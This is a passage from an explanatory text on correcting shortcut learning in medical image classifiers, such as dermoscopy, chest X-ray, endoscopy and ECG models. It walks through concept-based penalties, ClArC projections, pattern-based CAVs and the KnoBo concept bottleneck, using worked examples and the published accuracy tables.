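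Suppose the raw score for melanoma is 2 × (dark corners) + 1 × (irregular streaks), and the model gives an image a 90% probability of melanoma. The factor 1 − 2*p* is −0.8, so the dark-corner derivative is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. With λ = 2,000, the value used in the experiments below, the penalty is 5,120, while the cross-entropy for a correct answer is 0.105. If the dark-corner weight falls from 2 to 0.01 and the prediction stays at 90%, the penalty falls to 0.128. Training therefore pushes this weight close to zero and has to reduce the remaining error through other concepts.

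The penalty can fail because a derivative describes only small changes. Suppose every training image has a dark-corner score near 0 or near 3. A model's output could be flat around both values and rise steeply between them, which would satisfy the penalty while still treating the two kinds of image differently. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically, for a simplified model, that the penalty works across the whole range only if the model is also forced to be very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

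The concept form also restricts only the layers after the concept scores. If a dark corner raises an image's score for "irregular streaks", the corner can still affect the prediction through that score. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, since they can learn to score "bone spur" from the wrong pixels.

### Five planted shortcuts

To test the method, Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 real ISIC images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class has a particular artefact, but the test images of that class do not. The researchers created these shortcuts by choosing images that already had the artefacts, rather than drawing them on. Melanomas and benign lesions are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

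| Artefact, and the class that always has it in training | Ordinary network | Projection onto concepts only | Projection, logic layer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners (melanoma) | 60.86% | 59.40% | 83.16% |
| Dark borders (benign) | 72.13% | 73.40% | 75.88% |
| Rulers (benign) | 77.87% | 77.93% | 80.38% |
| Hairs (benign) | 64.33% | 64.25% | 74.91% |
| Air pockets (melanoma) | 60.58% | 60.44% | 62.17% |

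Translating the representation into concepts changed little by itself. The complete method improved the average in all five parts, but the gains varied widely. For rulers, the gain was 2.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (more than five points).

The most striking result was for dark corners, where accuracy on melanomas rose from 23.48% to 84.95%. The starting accuracy was far below chance because every melanoma in the training set had dark corners, so any training image without them was benign. However, the published figures imply that accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to about 81%, since overall accuracy is the average of the two class accuracies when the classes are equal in size.

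Air pockets affected the ordinary network less. It already recognised 55.77% of melanomas in images without them, and the complete method raised this to 60%. Yan and colleagues suggest that air pockets are a relatively weak confounder.

Yan and colleagues also tried the equivalent of flattening the asthma curve, setting the weight on dark corners to zero after training and rescaling the others. Accuracy was 57.21% with a simple linear layer and 54.94% with the logic layer, both lower than the ordinary network's 60.86%. They say such edits also harm predictions for the other class. A likely reason is that dark corners separated the training classes perfectly, so the model could fit the training data without good weights for the weaker clinical concepts. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, asthma explained only a small part of who died, and the rest of the model was already sound when the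 editors removed the asthma effect.

Training with the penalty is not enough either. A single linear layer trained with it reached 47.09% accuracy, worse than guessing, while two ordinary layers trained with it reached 83.09%, almost the same as the logic layer. So the logic layer contributes a set of readable rules, and the accuracy seems to depend on retraining more than one layer.

### Smaller gains on ordinary images

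Yan and colleagues ran one test on a dataset in which they had planted no spurious signal. They took a network already trained on skin diseases and trained it further on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs. They then used the penalty to discourage the network from using the concept "dark skin" and tested it on 656 images from a separate collection, DDI. The AUROC rose from 0.6336 to 0.6457, and projection alone accounted for more than a quarter of that gain. On the darkest skin, the AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.600, but the standard deviations between runs were 0.015 and 0.018.

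The model in this test had a different problem from the one in ConfDerm. Fitzpatrick 17k has 2,168 images of dark skin, compared with 7,755 of light skin and 6,098 of intermediate tones. The network may do badly on dark skin because it was trained on too few examples of how diseases look there, not because it treats dark skin as evidence for a diagnosis. Making the network ignore a concept does not give it more examples to learn from.

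*Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) reports a larger benefit from a different method for reducing skin-tone bias, which adds outputs to the network during training. The method improved performance on a set of clinical photographs by 14.8% over the baseline. The photographs seem to include more dark skin than the ISIC training data, but their origin is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from handling skin tone better.

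Even for a true artefact, the benefit of removing the shortcut depends on how closely the artefact follows the diagnosis. Suppose dark corners appear in 30% of melanomas and 20% of benign images. Seeing them multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.5, and not seeing them multiplies the odds by 0.875. Few diagnoses depend on factors this close to 1, so removing the shortcut changes few answers. In the ConfDerm training images, by contrast, the absence of dark corners multiplied the odds by zero. If the test images have the same link as the training images, removing the shortcut discards useful information, as at hospital A in the worked example. Yan and colleagues give this as a reason for building ConfDerm.

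Real artefacts seem to be individually weak predictors of malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from a teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, and found only modest correlations. They suggest that networks perform well even when the lesion is hidden because they may combine many weak signals, or may use differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely. If so, methods that need a person to name the shortcut would be less useful.

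### Interventions on reversed test sets

Bissoto and colleagues also tested whether an intervention could remove all seven artefacts at once. They divided the ISIC images into "trap sets", in which the artefacts are strongly linked to malignancy in the training data and the link is reversed in the test data. Their main intervention adds seven small classifiers trained to detect the artefacts from the network's features. Training reverses the sign of these classifiers' gradients before they reach the feature extractor, which pushes it to produce features with less information about the artefacts. A simpler alternative replaces everything outside the lesion with the average training image.

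The table gives AUROCs for one network design, ResNet-18, averaged over five splits of the data. None of the training images came from the Atlas, so its columns are the closest thing here to an external test. Its dermoscopic images resemble the training data, and its clinical images are ordinary photographs of the same kinds of lesion.

| Training | Reversed ISIC test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
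|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Artefact signals reversed | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Replacing the background gave the best result on the reversed test and the worst on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Hiding the artefacts left the network performing near chance on the reversed test but improved its results on both sets of Atlas images. A team that chose between these methods using only the reversed test would have picked the wrong one for the Atlas. A possible reason is that the background also contains useful information, such as how the lesion compares with the surrounding skin.

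Bissoto and colleagues conclude that current methods "are not ready" to solve the problem. The one clear improvement they point to is on clinical photographs, where the AUROC was 0.701 compared with 0.634. But the two figures come from different network designs, so the difference may not be due to the intervention. The ResNet-18 comparison is cleaner, and its gain on clinical photographs was only 0.024, about the size of the variation between splits.

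In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested DISC on the same kind of trap sets. They used an image generator to illustrate 224 concepts, such as "stripes", and learned a CAV for each. DISC groups the training images into clusters and measures how strongly each cluster would push the classifier to use each concept. If this varies a lot between clusters, DISC treats the concept as spurious. It then blends pictures of the concept into training images of the other class, so that the concept no longer separates the classes.

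DISC flagged "dotted", "stripes" and "stained" as the concepts most likely to be spurious. Wu and colleagues matched these to gel bubbles, rulers and ink, so the method had found rough equivalents of artefacts that nobody had labelled for it. AUROC on the reversed test rose from 0.364 with ordinary training, which is worse than guessing, to 0.551 with DISC, which is barely better than guessing. The best of the 11 other methods they compared, invariant risk minimisation, reached 0.455.

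DISC would also be a poor fit for ConfDerm. Wu and colleagues note that if an artefact appears in every training image of a class, no algorithm can tell from the data whether the artefact or the lesion is the real sign. A person can tell, which is the argument for the human step in Yan and colleagues' method.

### Coloured patches

Coloured stickers are a much stronger shortcut than the seven artefacts are on average. In a widely used selection of ISIC images, about half of the benign lesions have a sticker beside them and the cancers do not. Heo and colleagues used these images to test the original pixel penalty, with masks over the stickers. Accuracy on benign lesions without a sticker rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, so the network relied less on stickers. But accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

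That could be a bad tradeoff for a screening tool, because it would miss about 16 more of every 100 cancers. Heo and colleagues got a better balance when they also trained the network on images whose sticker pixels were altered to cause as much error as possible. This version scored 69.6% on benign lesions without a sticker and 70.4% on cancers.

The most recent attempt removes the affected images instead. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used only unlabelled nature photographs to train a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words, to write descriptions that distinguish one image from another. On 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", though nobody had told it about the stickers. A simple classifier scored each image against a bank of such phrases and predicted the diagnosis from those scores.

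Xiang and colleagues used the phrases to flag 6,463 training images, removed them and retrained the classifier. To measure the effect, they added a sticker to malignant test images that the classifier got right. The sticker changed the answer to benign in 74.9% of cases before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards.

When an image contained a sticker, the retrained classifier therefore still missed most of the cancers it would otherwise have caught. One reason may be that the filter missed some affected images. It found 83.4% of them, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had the artefact. These figures imply that roughly 1,200 affected images remained in the training data. The filtering also removed thousands of benign examples, which may have made the classifier more likely to call any lesion malignant. Some of the 15-point improvement could come from that shift rather than from relying less on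 stickers.

Xiang and colleagues discovered the stickers without labels, but they needed labels for the filtering. They chose which groups of phrases to filter on by using a record of which images came from SONIC, the part of the ISIC archive that contains benign lesions photographed with stickers. A team with that record could have deleted the SONIC images directly.

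## Four medical datasets: removing a concept's direction from the network

Yan and colleagues gave their network new final layers, and Xiang and colleagues deleted training images. A third option is to keep the trained network and correct a single direction inside it. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, tries this on skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Its four-step cycle, called Reveal2Revise, is to find a shortcut, model it as a CAV, correct the network and test it again.

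To measure the effect of a correction, the researchers needed shortcuts they fully controlled, so they inserted one artefact into each dataset, only in examples of one class.

| Data | Size | Class with the artefact | Inserted artefact | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, skin lesions | 25,331 images | Melanoma | Black circle, as in a microscope view | 20% |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 images | Any disease | Timestamp | 10% |
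| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Enlarged heart | Raised brightness | 10% |
| PTB-XL, ECGs | 21,837 recordings | Thickened left heart muscle | Constant high value in the first second of one lead | 50% |

The networks learned all four shortcuts. ResNet50, a standard image network, mistook 2% of other skin lesions for melanoma, but 85% once the researchers added the black circle. For endoscopy, the timestamp raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 48%.

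### Finding the shortcut

The search starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back through the network and gives each neuron or pixel a share of the credit. The researchers then group images whose predictions have similar credit patterns. The black circle is always in the same place, so they can find it by comparing pixel heatmaps. Rulers can lie anywhere in a photograph, so their heatmaps have little in common, and images with rulers form a cluster only when the researchers compare credit patterns among neurons deeper in the network.

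Looking for unusual clusters can miss a shortcut that the network uses routinely. In the ECG data, half of the recordings with thickened heart muscle had the artefact, so relying on it looked normal. Another method, which sorts predictions into typical strategies, isolated the artefact. One strategy covered 50% of the test recordings in that class, exactly the share with the artefact. As in Yan and colleagues' method, a person still has to judge each cluster.

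The next step is to fit a CAV to the suspicious images and use it to rank the rest. Annotators check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and refit the CAV. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the ranking's AUROC rose from 0.70 with activations from the fourth convolutional layer of the VGG16 network to 0.98 with those from the tenth. Some of the high-scoring X-rays contained a pacemaker but had been labelled as having none.

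### Projection, penalty and reactive correction

The corrections belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The simplest is P-ClArC, which needs no retraining. Each time the network processes an image, P-ClArC replaces the activation along the CAV with the average for images without the artefact. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, write the new activation as

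*a*′ = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − *m*)] *v*

where *a* is the original activation, *v* is the CAV with length 1, and *m* is the mean activation of images without the artefact. The bracket measures how far the image lies from that mean along *v*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

For example, an endoscopy model might have two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in the chosen layer. A timestamp adds 4 to *a*₁ and doesn't change *a*₂, so *v* = (1, 0). Of the images without a timestamp, half show healthy tissue, a quarter obvious disease and a quarter subtle disease. In these images, *a*₁ is 0 for healthy tissue and 2 for either kind of disease. Its average is 1, so the projection sets *a*₁ to 1 in every image, with or without a timestamp. The later layers compute the score *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2 and report disease if it is positive.

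| Image | Activation | Score | Activation after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0, 0) | −2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Obvious disease | (2, 3) | 3 | (1, 3) | 2 |
| Subtle disease | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Healthy, with timestamp | (4, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Subtle disease, with timestamp | (6, 0.5) | 4.5 | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The projection corrects the false alarm on the healthy image with a timestamp. But disease also raises the first number, so the model now misses subtle disease even in images without a timestamp. This is collateral damage, the loss of medically valid information caused by removing a shortcut entangled with it. P-ClArC would avoid it only if every other concept's direction were perpendicular to the CAV.

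RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network instead, which means training it further from its current state. It adapts the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty from pixels to the latent representation, and adds this term to the usual loss:

λ (*v* · ∂*s*/∂*a*)²

Here *s* is the network's output for the chosen class, and the bracketed term is the rate at which *s* changes as the activation moves along the CAV. The researchers need to know only which images contain the artefact, not where it is, so they can use the method for a change in brightness, which no mask can outline.

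In the example, *s* rises by 1 for each unit along *v*, so the penalty is λ. Fine-tuning could bring the penalty to zero by changing the score to 4*a*₂ − 1. This gives −1 for both healthy images and +1 for both images of subtle disease, so every answer is right. The projection failed on subtle disease because it left the later layers unchanged. Fine-tuning lets those layers put more weight on the second number.

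Reactive P-ClArC applies the projection only when a condition holds. Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions, separately and together. One is that a detector finds the artefact, and the other is that the network predicts a class linked to it. With a perfect detector, the subtle disease keeps its score of 0.5 in an image without a timestamp, and the model identifies it, but the score still drops to −0.5 when the image has a timestamp. The reactive version therefore limits the harm to patients whose images contain the artefact.

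### The best separator can be the wrong direction

All three methods depend on *v*. The usual CAV comes from a linear classifier trained to detect the artefact, but *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a classifier can give the wrong direction.

Suppose two numbers represent each image. A timestamp adds 1 to the first number, and bright lighting adds 3 to both. Without a timestamp, a dark image is at (0, 0) and a bright one at (3, 3). With a timestamp, they are at (1, 0) and (4, 3). The first number alone can't identify timestamps, since it is 3 for a bright image without one and only 1 for a dark image with one. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the lighting, leaving 0 for images without a timestamp and 1 for images with one. The best separating direction is therefore (1, −1), even though adding a timestamp moves an image along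 (1, 0).

Projecting out (1, −1) would move the two timestamped images to (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5) and leave the others in place. The separating classifier could no longer detect the timestamp, but the later layers still could, because each timestamped image would look slightly brighter than its counterpart.

Pahde and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on brain recordings. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict the activation from the label. With *t* = 1 for images that have the artefact and 0 for the rest, the pattern-based CAV is

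*h* = (1 / (*N* σ²)) Σ (*a*ₙ − *ā*)(*t*ₙ − *t̄*)

where *N* is the number of images, σ² is the variance of *t*, and the bars mark averages. With yes-or-no labels, this reduces to the mean activation with the artefact minus the mean without it. In the example, that is (2.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1, 0), the correct direction.

To check this in real networks, the researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the artefact and measured how each pair's activations differed. Pattern-based CAVs matched these differences better than CAVs from classifiers in every convolutional layer of VGG16, on all three datasets tested. Classifiers were still better at detecting whether an artefact was present. In Reveal2Revise, classifier CAVs are therefore better suited to finding affected images, and pattern-based CAVs to correcting the network.

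The choice of CAV made a large difference in one experiment. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. VGG16 was 82% accurate on clean test images but 28% accurate when every test image had a timestamp. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on the timestamped images to 36% with a CAV from a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier, and to 69% with a pattern-based CAV. Accuracy on clean images fell by one or two points. In ResNet50, the difference between the two CAVs was much smaller, 68% against 71%.

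A difference of means cancels out lighting only if the lighting is similar in both groups. If every timestamped image shows disease, the difference also contains whatever distinguishes diseased from healthy tissue. Bareeva and colleagues reduced this problem by pasting the artefact onto clean images and comparing each image with its own copy. For reflections in skin photographs, this raised the CAV's average cosine similarity to the true direction from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. This method works when an artefact is easy to paste, but not for something like a hospital's patient mix.

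### Accuracy with and without the artefact

*Ensuring medical AI safety* tests each corrected network on a clean test set and on a copy in which every image has the artefact, whatever its class. The table gives accuracies for ResNet50. The pixel penalty used exact masks of the artefact, so the researchers did not apply it to brightness.

| Method | Skin, clean | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest, clean | Chest, brightened |
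|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Pixel penalty | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

RR-ClArC did best on all three sets with artefacts, and its clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. In endoscopy it almost closed the gap between the two tests. Plain projection lost 14 points of clean accuracy in endoscopy, or about 150 extra errors on a test set of roughly 1,070 images, and nine points on chest X-rays. These losses contradict the paper's conclusion that every method kept clean accuracy high.

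The reactive version matches the uncorrected network on clean images and comes within a point of plain projection on images with the artefact. An almost perfect detector would produce this result, and the inserted artefacts were easy to detect. In ResNet50, CAVs distinguished images with a timestamp from those without one at an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every layer tested.

Plain projection also scored higher on endoscopy images with a timestamp (0.92) than on the same images without one (0.83). If it had removed all of the timestamp's influence, the two figures should be almost equal. Perhaps the projection pushed predictions too far towards "no disease", and the remaining timestamp signal pushed them partway back.

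The 14-point drop in accuracy may overstate how much medical information the network lost. In the worked example, subtle disease still scored higher than healthy tissue after the projection (−0.5 against −1), and a lower threshold would have caught it. RR-ClArC's 0.97 on clean images suggests that the network still had enough valid information to use once training could adjust the later layers. An AUROC for the projected model would help distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of information, but the paper reports only accuracy.

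The damage also depends on the network. In VGG16, plain projection cut clean accuracy on skin lesions from 0.85 to 0.42, while reactive projection kept it at 0.84. On ECGs, plain projection caused no measurable loss, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.96.

The ECG results also show that accuracy can stay high when a network relies on a shortcut. Without correction, inserting the artefact lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the network diagnosed thickened heart muscle in 43% of the patients who didn't have it. If accuracy is an average over all 23 conditions, a 43-point error in one of them lowers the average by less than two points. Projection cut these false alarms to 2%, RR-ClArC to 9% and the pixel penalty only to 32%.

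### Two measures of reliance

The researchers also measured reliance on the artefact more directly, using two scores where lower is better. Relevance is the share of credit for a prediction that falls on the artefact's pixels. Concept sensitivity is the distance from one half of the share of artefact images for which a small step along the CAV raises the output. A score of 0 means the step has no consistent effect, and 0.5 means the effect is the most consistent.

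| Method (ResNet50) | Relevance, skin | Relevance, endoscopy | Sensitivity, skin | Sensitivity, endoscopy | Sensitivity, chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Pixel penalty | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

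These measures often give results that conflict with each other and with accuracy. After RR-ClArC, skin predictions had no consistent sensitivity to the black circle, but the circle still received 42% of the credit. On chest X-rays, projection raised accuracy on brightened images from 0.44 to 0.76, while sensitivity barely changed. This is partly because the sensitivity measure counts only whether each image's output rises or falls, not by how much. RR-ClArC also has an advantage on sensitivity, since its training penalises almost the same quantity.

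Tests on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, give the clearest warning against relying on concept sensitivity alone to judge whether a shortcut has been removed. For these networks, the researchers reported the size of the sensitivity, which RR-ClArC reduced to 0.00 on all three image datasets. Yet accuracy on images with the artefact hardly changed. It rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for skin lesions and from 0.25 to 0.31 for chest X-rays, and stayed at 0.42 for endoscopy.

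Plain projection failed in the transformers too, with accuracies of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.32. Projection involves no training that would let the network learn a way around the correction, so the CAV probably captured only part of the artefact's effect from the start. The pixel penalty, which doesn't use a CAV, did better on skin lesions (0.59) and endoscopy (0.54), though it lowered clean accuracy on skin lesions from 0.81 to 0.77.

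All these tests used images from the same collections as the training data, with artefacts the researchers had inserted. The results show that some corrections reduce reliance on a known and fairly uniform signal, but not how accurate a classifier would be at a new hospital. The researchers also found real pacemakers, plasters and endoscope insertion tubes with their search methods, but they reported accuracy after correction only for the inserted artefacts.

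### Real plasters, skin markers and reflections

Pahde and colleagues came closer to real conditions by cutting plasters out of ISIC photographs and pasting them onto other test images. In VGG16, the plasters lowered accuracy from 83% to 75%, and RR-ClArC with a pattern-based CAV raised it to 79%. In three other networks, the correction changed accuracy on these images by at most one point. Two of them, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, had lost only about five points to the plasters. This fits Bissoto and colleagues' finding that individual real artefacts tend to be weak predictors.

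Bareeva and colleagues corrected for three real ISIC artefacts at once: plasters, skin-marker ink and reflections. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images that contain none of these artefacts.

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | Reactive, artefact detected | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
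| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Plain projection lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy and cut its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.0% to 8.5%. The corrected network apparently gave every image the same diagnosis. A classifier that did this and was right 51.5% of the time would have an F1 score of 68% for that diagnosis and zero for the other seven, which averages 8.5%.

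The researchers also found signs of entanglement in the activations. Clean images had different scores along the CAV for reflections, when they should all have had the same score if it encoded only reflections. Some of the highest scores came from images with pale skin or white patches, which may matter for diagnosis. The CAVs for the three artefacts also overlapped with the average directions of several diagnoses.

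Reactive correction protected accuracy on clean images but helped little on some images with artefacts. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1%. Plain projection raised it to 56.8%, but projection triggered by the artefact detector raised it to only 27.6%. They explain that the conditions that trigger the correction are sometimes inaccurate, so it isn't applied when it should be.

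In EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on images with real artefacts fell from 83.9% to 60.7%, whether or not the detector was used. Some of that drop may come from losing a shortcut that gave the right answer, as at hospital A in the worked example, and some from unintended damage to other information the network uses. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 images, so we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

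### Separating entangled concepts

Another response to collateral damage is to look for cleaner directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit CAVs for many concepts together and penalise any overlap:

*L* = *L*(CAV) + α ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The first term keeps each CAV aligned with its own concept. The second term is the sum of the squared differences between *CC*ᵀ and *I*. Each row of *C* is one CAV, so when the CAVs have length 1, *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine of the angle between every pair. *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is what *CC*ᵀ would be if all the CAVs were perpendicular. If α is too large, the CAVs become perpendicular but no longer represent the concepts.

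In photographs of celebrities, CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped because both occur mostly in pictures of men. The penalty made the CAVs almost perpendicular, and they still detected the concepts nearly as well. Erogullari and colleagues report that removing a shortcut then did less harm to related concepts, but they tested only faces and computer-generated birds. The penalty changes only the CAVs, not the network. If a timestamp moves activations partly along the direction for disease, removing a CAV that was forced away from that direction will leave part of the shortcut in place.

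A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to look for separate concepts without labels. It converts an activation *a* into a much longer list of numbers *c*, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, *a* ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … . Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists with many active entries. Because the list is longer than the activation, the autoencoder has room for more concepts than the layer has neurons. Ideally, the timestamp and inflamed tissue would get separate entries, so that suppressing the first would leave the second unchanged, but this separation isn't guaranteed.

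*Ensuring medical AI safety* listed sparse autoencoders as future work, and evidence on their use in medical models is still scarce. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on CheXpert to identify spurious concepts automatically, then trained the classifier not to rely on them. They report that accuracy in the worst-performing group reached its ceiling in a version of the task with a confounder.

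Their penalty generalises RR-ClArC. It squares the difference between the output for an activation and the output after the unwanted concept in that activation is changed. The change can be larger than the infinitesimal step used in a derivative, so the penalty can also penalise a jump in the output between images with and without the artefact.

Fel and colleagues penalise only the output's dependence on the concept, so they accept that the concept may remain detectable in the network after training (leakage). In most of their experiments, a newly fitted linear classifier could still detect it.

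They also found that projection can remove less than it seems to. On a benchmark of bird photographs in which the background predicted the label, projecting out the background's direction could leave information about the background in how activations varied together. A linear classifier could not recover that information, but a quadratic one, which also uses products of activations, could.

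## Chest X-rays and skin lesions: restricting a model to concepts from the medical literature

The corrections in the last section start from an artefact that someone has already found. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) instead decide in advance which concepts a classifier may use, so nobody has to identify the shortcuts. Their method, KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), is a concept bottleneck model with 150 concepts, which a language model draws from medical articles.

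### Building the bottleneck

A search engine looks up the name of each diagnosis in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and passes the top ten results to GPT-4. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there lung collapse?" The questions cannot contain the name of the diagnosis, and each keeps a link to its source. The new questions become the next search terms, and the process repeats until there are about 200 questions. The researchers keep the 150 that a classifier can answer most accurately.

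An image encoder, which the researchers trained to match medical images with text, turns each image into a list of numbers *x*. For each X-ray question, a second language model reads 2,000 radiology reports and marks whether each one implies a yes. Those marks train a small classifier that scores concept *j* from the image alone:

*g*ⱼ(*x*) = σ(*w*ⱼ · *x*)

Here *w*ⱼ is a list of weights and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The score for diagnosis *k* is then a weighted sum of the 150 concept scores:

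*s*ₖ = Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ *g*ⱼ(*x*)

A language model also states in advance whether each concept should count for a diagnosis (*P*ₖⱼ = +1) or against it (*P*ₖⱼ = −1). Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty for departing from these signs:

(1 / *NM*) Σₖ Σⱼ |tanh(*W*ₖⱼ) − *P*ₖⱼ|

*N* is the number of diagnoses, *M* is the number of concepts, and tanh maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. If the expected sign is positive, a weight of 2 adds 0.036 to the sum and a weight of −2 adds 1.964. With two diagnoses and 150 concepts, the sum is divided by 300, so one weight with the wrong sign adds only about 0.006 to the loss. The penalty therefore discourages unexpected signs but doesn't forbid them. It also has no way to mark a concept as irrelevant to a diagnosis, so it pushes every weight away from zero.

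The penalty and the PubMed articles each add little to KnoBo's performance, and the articles mainly let a doctor check where a question came from. Yang and colleagues compute an overall accuracy that gives equal weight to confounded and ordinary datasets. Removing the penalty lowered this accuracy from 73.7% to 71.7% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 78.1% on skin lesions. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without seeing any articles, accuracy was 72.9% on X-rays and 77.7% on skin lesions.

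### Ten reversed tests

The researchers built ten confounded datasets with two classes each, five from chest X-rays and five from ISIC skin images. In training, all images of one class come from one group and all images of the other class come from another. For example, all the X-rays showing atelectasis (airless lung tissue) might come from the NIH, and all those showing fluid around the lungs from Stanford's CheXpert collection. The test set reverses this pairing. Both classes are equally common in the test set, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

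The table compares KnoBo with a vision transformer fine-tuned on each dataset. "Same link" means accuracy on held-out images with the same confounding as the training data.

| Dataset and confounder | Transformer, same link | Transformer, reversed | KnoBo, same link | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray, age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
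| X-ray, standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray, race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray, hospital | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Skin, sex | 92.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Skin, age | 95.0% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin, body site | 94.8% | 38.3% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin, skin colour | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

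On average, KnoBo raised accuracy on the reversed X-ray tests from 17.0% to 58.8%. For skin lesions, the paper reports a rise from 47.6% to 70.5%, although its five individual results average 71.9%. On tests that kept the link intact, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.7% for X-rays and from 95.6% to 86.0% for skin lesions. This is the same kind of drop as at hospital A in the worked example.

KnoBo's average score on X-rays combines very different results. It scored about 79% when the confounder was sex or race, but close to chance or worse for the other three. A score well below 50% means that the model still relies more on the shortcut than on the medical evidence. Age and position change how the heart and lungs look on an X-ray, which may be why restricting the model to medical questions doesn't remove their influence.

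Some of the improvement on X-rays doesn't depend on the bottleneck. The researchers also fine-tuned the image encoder on the same concept labels and put an ordinary linear classifier on top. This model averaged 55.1% on the reversed X-ray tests, less than four points behind KnoBo, but its 59.1% average on the reversed skin tests was well behind KnoBo's.

On five skin datasets without a planted confounder, KnoBo scored lower than the transformer, averaging 78.1% compared with 84.3%. On five X-ray datasets without one, it scored higher, averaging 73.1% compared with 70.2%. The researchers attribute the weaker skin result to the concept labels. ISIC images have no clinical reports, so the vision-language model GPT-4V wrote captions for 56,590 of them.

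### Why the two hospital tests came out differently

In the hospital tests, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 77.5% on skin lesions and from 0.1% to 52.3% on X-rays. Random guessing would score 50%, so it would have achieved nearly all of the X-ray gain. When a test reverses the shortcut, a model can improve to 50% just by no longer relying on it, without learning to recognise the disease.

KnoBo's other X-ray score shows that it wasn't answering at random. The same-link and reversed sets are the same size, so combining them gives a test in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated. Accuracy on this test is the average of the two scores, which is 50.0% for the transformer and 72.0% for KnoBo. The transformer based its answers only on the hospital, while KnoBo had learned something about the diagnosis.

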